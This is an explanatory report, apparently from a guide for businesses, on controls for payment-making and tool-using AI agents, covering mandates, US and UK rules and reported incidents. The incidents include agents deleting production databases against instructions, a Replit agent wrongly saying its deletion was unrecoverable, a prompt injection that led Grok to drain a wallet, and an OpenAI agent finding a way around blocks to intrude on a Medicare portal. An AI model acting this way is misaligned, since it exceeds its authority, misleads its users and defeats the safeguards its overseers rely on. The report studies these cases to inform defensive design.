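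AP2 recommends the shortest expiry time that lets the agent finish its task. This limits the damage from a forgotten mandate, but a user who changes her mind needs a way to revoke the mandate before it expires. A legal alert on Mondaq advises platforms to let users easily narrow or withdraw an agent's authority, and to apply the change before the next payment. The user should probably tell her bank as well as the platform, since notice to the bank can affect who bears the loss.

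Visa and Mastercard have also issued rules or guidance for payments by agents. According to Mondaq, these are meant to slow adoption somewhat, get users to define accurately what they are delegating, and keep the transactions secure. Under Visa's requirements, a platform that lets users place orders through agents must register with the network, authenticate the user's instruction, enforce controls that match what the user delegated, and keep detailed records of each transaction.

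Visa's requirement makes the platform responsible for the controls, so the check that compares a purchase with the user's instruction may still run on the same platform as the agent. Registration gives Visa some leverage over a careless platform, but any fine comes after the payment. Compliance doesn't protect the platform from customers who claim that its agent exceeded their instructions. The requirement covers platforms for buyers, so it seems to matter little to a retailer whose support agent only issues refunds.

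### Who bears the loss

If an agent exceeds its instructions and the payment goes through, US law treats the loss differently depending on the type of payment. The table is based on Mondaq's account.

| Payment | Law | Likely result |
|---|---|---|
| Electronic transfer from a consumer's account | Regulation E | The law presumes that the consumer authorized the transfer if she gave the agent her credentials, even if it went beyond what she intended |
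| Consumer credit card | Regulation Z | The payment is arguably authorized, but the consumer can dispute goods that she didn't accept or that didn't arrive as agreed, and the merchant usually bears the loss |
| Commercial payment order or any wire transfer | Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code | The payment generally binds the customer if the bank followed an agreed, commercially reasonable security procedure in good faith |

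The last row matters most for a retailer whose agent pays suppliers. A forged email could lead the agent to send $3,800 to a thief's account. If the agent used the right credentials and the bank followed the agreed procedure, the retailer will probably bear the loss even though nobody at the company wanted the payment, because the bank correctly established that the order came from the retailer's system. The retailer could ask the bank for a stricter procedure, such as requiring an employee to confirm every new payee from a device that the agent can't use.

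These rules mostly settle disputes between a user and a bank, not whether the company that provides the agent should compensate the user. Courts would have to decide that by applying general legal principles to the user's instructions, the agent's interpretation of them and the existing records. In an example from Mondaq, an agent books a connecting flight that meets every stated limit but leaves only an hour to clear customs and recheck the bags. The user never specified a longer connection, but arguably assumed the ticket would be usable.

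Wagman would settle such cases in advance, perhaps by assigning the loss to whoever could have prevented it most cheaply. She cites the introduction of chip cards, when the card industry made companies that hadn't adopted the chips bear certain fraud losses, which gave them a strong reason to upgrade. A similar rule for agents might make a merchant liable if it accepted an order without a mandate, and the agent's provider liable if the mandate didn't match the user's instruction. Wagman doubts that the industry will write such a rule by itself, because each company would prefer the loss to fall on another.

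### Reversing a payment

A consumer who disputes a card purchase can get her money back through a chargeback, in which the card issuer credits her account and the merchant loses the payment. This makes an agent's mistakes less serious for her, but if she simply dislikes what the agent chose, she has a reason to claim that the merchant failed to deliver what she ordered. A merchant with too many chargebacks risks penalties or the loss of its card processing. Large merchants may be able to pass this risk to the agent's platform by contract, but small ones have less bargaining power.

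Bank payments can offer protection too. GoCardless' *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026) describes the payment company's trial with Trussell, a UK charity that supports food banks. A donor discusses a donation with an agent, then confirms it on a GoCardless checkout page inside the chat. This sets up an ordinary Direct Debit, which lets the charity collect agreed amounts from the donor's account. The donor can cancel at any time, and the UK's Direct Debit Guarantee applies. GoCardless, which sells this service, concludes that bank payments suit agents better than cards. The trial is also weak evidence about agents that pay on their own, because a person confirmed the donation.

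These protections are for the buyer. They give the retailer no obvious way to recover the extra $342 if its agent refunds $380 for a $38 kettle. The retailer can ask the customer to return the money or perhaps go to court, but neither is attractive for that amount. For refunds, a limit applied before the payment is therefore more useful than any right to reverse it.

### What the UK regulator expects

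The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises banks and payment firms, published its guidance on AI agents, *Our approach to Agentic AI*, on November 24, 2026. It sets out the FCA's expectations for financial firms, technology providers and social media platforms. The FCA asks firms to prepare for customers who use AI agents. According to The Paypers' *FCA outlines agentic AI expectations for UK firms*, a firm should work out how to recognize an agent, what the customer has consented to and what the agent may do. It should also consider whether to accept payments that an agent instructs or that come from a wallet an agent controls, and what liabilities this could create.

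A bank can decline all payments made by agents. This would be the most reliable control, as long as the bank can recognize an agent. An agent that uses its owner's login may be hard to distinguish from its owner.

Responsibility stays with the firm and its senior managers, even if another company built the system. Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms* quotes the FCA's demand that firms understand the controls they need "in real time and in stress situations". A firm that installs a governance layer and never tests it would struggle to meet that standard. The FCA can fine firms, ban individuals from regulated work and prosecute.

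Technology companies may fall under the same rules if their agents provide payment services or financial advice. CNA's *AI financial services trigger regulation warning from UK watchdog* notes that the guidance appeared on the day Meta launched its personal agent Muse in the UK. Meta says Muse can make purchases and chase refunds. A retailer's support agent may soon receive many of its claims from other agents, which can keep repeating a request.

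The guidance leaves the technical design to firms. Retailers usually aren't regulated financial firms, so they will more likely notice the effects through their banks or payment providers. More detail may follow. The Paypers' *FCA sets out AI good and poor practice for UK firms* (2026) reports that the FCA plans a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution. The regulator also wants firms to report significant AI failures and near misses. According to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), it isn't asking for new powers over AI for now. In a survey by the FCA and the Bank of England, 80% of the 105 firms that answered in full had deployed agents, mostly to support decisions that people make and carry out.

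### Payment systems as a control point for AI agents

Denton, who works in the Bank of England's payments division, goes much further than the FCA. In *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?*, he argues that governments could use the payment system to control AI agents in general. Payments are easy to measure, and most pass through a few large institutions that can observe and block them. Banks already do this to enforce sanctions and anti-money-laundering laws. Denton wrote the piece for Bank Underground, a blog where Bank of England staff publish their own views.

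His suggestions include a register of wallets that agents control, spending caps for those wallets, alerts for unusual activity and a power to cut off agents in an emergency. People would keep their present freedom over their own accounts. Governments could also relax the rules if the dangers proved smaller than expected, which makes the proposal easier to defend than a ban.

Cryptocurrency is the obvious way around such controls, but Denton argues that most useful purchases still require ordinary money and that authorities can monitor the exchanges where people convert one into the other. This seems right for an agent hiring people or renting computers today, but it becomes less convincing as more sellers accept cryptocurrency directly. A more immediate problem is that a register covers only the agents that someone has registered. A person who gives an unregistered agent her own card details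 enables it to make payments, and the bank may never find out.

Denton also claims that AI systems without access to finance can't act on a meaningful scale. This is doubtful for theft of customer data, because an agent that can read 10,000 customer records and send email can do a great deal of harm without paying anyone. Copies of that data also don't have to pass through a bank or any equivalent institution.

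## Reported incidents in deployed systems

In August 2025, thieves copied customer records from many companies using credentials belonging to Drift, an AI chatbot that companies put on their websites. The credentials were OAuth tokens, which let one online service act on data in another, and they connected Drift to Salesforce, where companies keep customer records. The thieves didn't need a payment system. A retailer's support agent has much the same kind of access as Drift had.

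### Stolen tokens, and one restriction that worked

Salesloft, the company behind Drift, confirmed that intruders entered its development platform between March and June 2025 and took Drift OAuth tokens, according to McDermott's *Salesloft Drift supply chain attack leads to widespread data theft*. The thieves used the tokens against Salesforce customers from August 8 to at least August 18. Google told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 organizations that might be affected. ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) lists support cases, accounts and sales opportunities among the stolen records, and says the thieves also sought keys to other cloud services. The thieves deleted traces of their queries to avoid detection.

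Every theft used genuine tokens, so the requests passed Salesforce's token check. Krebs on Security (2025) reports that Google found no vulnerability in Salesforce itself. The thefts did not involve the chatbot's model, so a governance layer in front of its tool calls would have recorded nothing unusual.

On August 20, Salesloft asked its customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce, which invalidated the old tokens, but it didn't mention that they had been stolen. Google published its warning six days later. According to Wiz, Salesforce and Salesloft revoked the tokens and removed the app from Salesforce's marketplace, and Google disabled Drift's connection to Google Workspace after the thieves had read a few mailboxes.

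Okta, which sells software for managing logins, also used Drift, and the thieves had one of its tokens but failed to get in. Okta's *The Salesloft incident* explains that the company's Salesforce account accepted connections only from approved internet addresses, and the thieves connected from a different one. Okta found the failed attempts when it searched its logs after hearing about the theft. According to Cyber Daily, Tanium, another security company, reported that the same thieves had gained limited access to its Salesforce data.

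This is unusually good evidence for a control outside the agent because the same attack succeeded elsewhere, though it comes from a security company describing its own success. The restriction also depends on where the thief connects from, so someone who could send requests through Salesloft's approved servers would presumably have gotten through.

Okta's security chief told CyberScoop that many companies don't restrict addresses because the work is manual and needs help from every supplier involved. Okta says in *First Drift, now Gainsight* that it also escaped a similar campaign that began in October 2025, in which attackers stole tokens from another application it used.

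### A hold on only one of two routes

PocketOS, a startup that makes software for car rental companies, lost its production database in April 2026. A coding agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing, when it ran into a credential problem. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which contained the live database. Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* dates the deletion to April 24.

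The hosting company, Railway, published its own account, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*. The agent had found a Railway token on the user's machine and sent the deletion request directly to Railway's API. Railway offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but this one gave access to everything in the account. Abdelwahab admits that the setup process made it easy to create a token with too much access.

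At least two other safeguards should have applied. According to *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (Chandler, 2026), PocketOS had instructed the agent not to run destructive commands unless someone asked for them. Railway also waited 48 hours before erasing a volume deleted from its dashboard, so the person could reverse the deletion. The agent used the programming interface, which erased volumes immediately.

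Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. The deletion also appeared to have removed the backups, but Railway eventually recovered the data, as PocketOS founder Jer Crane confirmed in a post quoted by Tom's Hardware. Crane had blamed the surrounding systems more than the model. TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database (and its backups)* lists his complaints, including that one request could erase a volume without confirmation and that the backups were on the same volume as the live data.

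Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions on both routes and to the backups. Abdelwahab also recommends Railway's MCP server, which issues short-lived tokens and has a fixed set of tools, "so it's not possible for an agent to go rogue". That claim is too strong, because PocketOS's agent used a token from outside its tools, and connecting it to a safer tool server wouldn't have removed that token from the disk.

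### Rules that depended on the agent

In July 2025, an agent from the coding platform Replit deleted the live database of Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr. Lemkin was using the agent to build an application and had declared a code freeze, which meant the agent was not to change anything.

The freeze seems to have been only an instruction to the model. Tom's Hardware reports that Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, promised afterwards that a freeze would actually hold. Nothing outside the model therefore checked the deletion, and the agent already had the access it needed to carry it out.

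The agent told Lemkin that he couldn't restore the database. Fortune (2025) reports that he recovered the data himself, so the lasting loss appears to have been small. The Stack is skeptical of the whole affair, partly because Replit already had a way to restore a project with one click. Masad still called the deletion unacceptable and, according to NDTV, promised Lemkin a refund and an investigation into the cause. Replit began automatically separating development databases from production databases, and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The separation is the stronger change, because an agent without access to the production database can't delete it.

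In early 2025, the *Washington Post* columnist Geoffrey Fowler asked Operator, an OpenAI agent that uses websites, to find the cheapest dozen eggs he could have delivered. Operator bought a dozen without asking him first. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1028* reports that the charge was $31.43 and that Operator was supposed to get the user's confirmation before any purchase.

Fowler had given Operator his logins for grocery delivery services so it could compare prices. In his article, archived by the AI Incident Database, he says he hadn't considered that the logins also gave it access to his saved credit cards. The shop received an order from a valid account with a valid card, much like the retailer in the earlier example of the unwanted shirt.

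When Fowler reported the incident to OpenAI, the company said that Operator had made a mistake and that it was examining why the agent "occasionally doesn't send confirmations". The wording, which the NZ Herald reprinted, suggests that the hold for confirmation worked only if Operator itself requested it. OpenAI promised stricter confirmation requirements.

### A transfer that passed the permission check

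In May 2026, a larger sum left the cryptocurrency wallet of Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. Bankr, a service that makes cryptocurrency transfers on request, had created the wallet automatically. BeInCrypto's *How AI Was Tricked Into Stealing $150,000 From Grok Wallet* reports that, according to Bankr's founder, nobody at xAI administered the wallet and Grok's account on the social network X controlled it entirely.

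An attacker sent a crypto wallet linked to Grok a digital collectible that unlocked the wallet's transfer tools. A coded message from the attacker then led Grok to authorize a transfer, and the wallet transferred out three billion tokens of the cryptocurrency DRB, worth $150,000 to $200,000 according to OECD's *AI Prompt Injection Exploit Drains Grok-Linked Crypto Wallet* (2026).

Unlike the deletion at PocketOS, this transfer went through the intended route. Bankr checked whether the wallet had permission to make transfers, and it did, because a stranger had just gifted it that permission. The instruction also came from the right account. This made Bankr another confused deputy, like Hardy's compiler.

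Bankr says about 80% of the funds were returned, though a group called the DRB Task Force disputes its account of the return. TodayOnChain reports that Bankr disabled actions triggered by replies on X and added optional address restrictions and keys with narrower permissions. Disabling those actions deals with the cause most directly. An address restriction like Okta's seems less relevant because the attacker never needed to connect to the wallet.

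### An agent with no credential to steal

On June 19, 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent retrieved public and non-public files from an Australian government portal that publishes statistics about Medicare, the country's health insurance program. The agent had no account or password for the site. OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending and was running it internally, with ordinary internet access and without some of the safeguards on its public models.

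Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages released to parliament. The agent first failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then found a flaw that let it run instructions on the Medicare portal's server through the portal's public reporting interface. According to OpenAI, the agent read parts of internal program files and settings, listed other files, and created a small test file. The company found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, personal information or credentials.

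The portal's own restrictions were meant to prevent this, and at first they did. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quotes Prime Minister Anthony Albanese as saying that the blocks had told the agent "no" and that it had found a way around them. The agent was not acting on an injected instruction. Of these cases, this is the clearest example of an agent responding to a refusal by finding another route.

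Nobody in Australia noticed the breach. OpenAI's security team had recorded it by August 12, while reviewing past agent runs after OpenAI's agents attacked the software platform Hugging Face in July. OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on September 10. The email went to an inbox for tips from the public, and the agency's security team opened it a day and a half later. The notification came 83 days after the breach.

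Albanese said an investigation would also cover why government systems had missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). The government set up a task force and asked for the portal's data to be moved to a newer, better-protected platform. OpenAI apologized and announced its own Australian task force, according to The Queenslander's *OpenAI apologises for Medicare hack, creates task force* (2026).

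Smaller businesses can face the same problem from their customers' agents. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's cybersecurity agency, discusses a news report about a personal assistant that booked gym classes further ahead than the rules allowed. The assistant also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't undo the change. A governance layer around the gym's own agents would not have stopped a customer's assistant, so the booking system would have needed to refuse the change.

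### Which controls would have helped

The table compares four controls across the six main incidents. Every entry is inferred from the published accounts, except the one for Okta's address restriction, which demonstrably blocked the thieves. The gateway column assumes a gateway without egress control or other restrictions.

| Incident | Gateway | Credential held elsewhere | Limit at the resource | Working hold |
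|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drift | No | No | Yes, as at Okta | Perhaps, for large exports |
| PocketOS | No | Yes | Yes, with a token for the test system only | Yes for the data, perhaps not for the outage |
| Replit | Yes, if every database command crossed it | Yes | Yes, with read-only access | Yes |
| Operator | Only if it recognized the purchase | Yes, if the logins gave no access to saved cards | Partly | Yes |
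| Grok's wallet | Yes, with a rule on amounts or recipients | Probably not | Yes, above the cap | Only if someone could review it |
| Medicare portal | Doubtful | No | Yes, with the flaw repaired | Doubtful |

A gateway is least effective when harmful requests don't have to pass through it. The Drift thieves used their own software, and PocketOS's agent contacted Railway directly. Egress control could have blocked the agent's connection to Railway, but the agent may have needed Railway for other work.

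Operator and the Medicare agent present a different difficulty because both worked through ordinary websites, where a purchase or an intrusion is a web request like any other. A gateway can check a tool call named "refund" with an amount much more easily than it can identify which click on a grocery site will charge a card. A list of approved addresses for the Medicare agent would probably have included the portal, because the research required it.

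Moving the credential would have helped most with the deletions. It would have done little to prevent the Drift theft, because Salesloft held the tokens on its customers' behalf and the thieves took them from there. A retailer that moves its payment key into a vault should therefore also restrict where the key can be used from and what it can do, in case someone steals it. In the wallet case, Bankr carried out the transfer itself, so hiding the key from Grok wouldn't have mattered.

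Limits at the resource would have helped in every case, though "limit" here covers measures as different as an approved address range and a repaired server. Limits also let some unauthorized actions through. A $20 limit on Fowler's card would have stopped the $31.43 purchase he hadn't authorized, but not an unauthorized purchase of $15. A daily cap on Grok's wallet would still have let the attacker take that day's allowance.

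A hold needs someone to decide whether the action should proceed. Railway's 48-hour delay suits deletions because the customer will usually notice a missing database within that time. Grok's wallet had no administrator, so a held transfer might have waited indefinitely, though the money would at least have stayed in place. Nobody is likely to review each web request from a research agent.

The two deletions ended fairly well because other copies of the data existed, but copies wouldn't help a retailer recover a spent refund or undo the leak of a customer's address.

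All of these judgments were also made after the failure was known, which makes it easy to pick the right rule. None of the accounts measures how much legitimate work that rule would have blocked.

### What incident reports can and can't establish

A well-documented incident shows that a failure can happen outside a laboratory, and sometimes identifies the cause. Abdelwahab's account does both. It describes the token's scope and the difference between the two deletion routes, and it includes admissions that don't flatter Railway. The bug reports Khan collected about agent frameworks are useful for the same reason.

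Neither kind of evidence gives a failure rate, which would require knowing how many agents have similar access, how often they use it and how many failures go unreported. Banks can't supply those numbers even for their own customers' accounts. Mother Jones' *Banks are struggling to protect customers from their own AI agents* (2026) cites a senior bank official who said that banks struggle to tell an agent the customer authorized from one that has exceeded its instructions. TechRadar's *America's biggest banks are racing to stop AI agents from going rogue* notes that the reports about these agents don't establish any financial losses.

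Prevented harm is even harder to count. Okta had unusual reasons to publish the failed break-in against it, because the attack was already famous and the company sells security. A retailer whose gateway blocks a $380 refund for a $38 kettle has no comparable reason to announce it, and may never find out whether it stopped a fraud or an honest claim. Published incidents therefore include far more control failures than successes, and counting them would make controls look less effective than they are.

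Other failures remain hidden for months or longer. OpenAI found the Medicare breach only by reviewing old records. In September 2026 it also acknowledged that it had not disclosed that its agents had written to outside websites. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that outside researchers had found about 17,000 posts on a nearly abandoned wiki for German software developers. OpenAI then promised a framework for reporting such behavior. A company that has published no incidents may have good controls, or it may not have looked for failures.

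Early accounts can also be wrong. OECD's *Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data* (2025), a public incident monitor entry with AI-generated text, describes permanent data loss. But Lemkin had posted that the restoration worked, as LatestLY shows. A count of losses based on that entry would include a recovered database.

Even the size and cause of a loss can be uncertain. In February 2026, a cryptocurrency trading agent called Lobstar Wilde sent a stranger about 1,000 times as many tokens as intended. *AI Crypto Bot "Accidentally" Drops 52 Million Memecoin, Flooding an X Wallet* (Sikder, 2026) put their value at roughly $250,000, but *The Lobstar Wilde Incident* (BlockEden.xyz, 2026) says they sold for closer to $40,000 because there were so few buyers. It also says that several analyses blamed a decimal error, while the agent's builder said it had crashed and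 lost its record of what its wallet contained. A limit on each transfer would guard against both failures, but a company would need to know which one occurred to fix the agent.

An agent's own explanation is poor evidence of what happened in an incident. Replit's agent said that it had "panicked" and that the database could not be recovered. The database was recoverable, and nobody could check whether the agent had panicked. Railway's records of which token made which request are much better evidence. A retailer would need the same kind of record from its payment service to work out how a bad refund went through.
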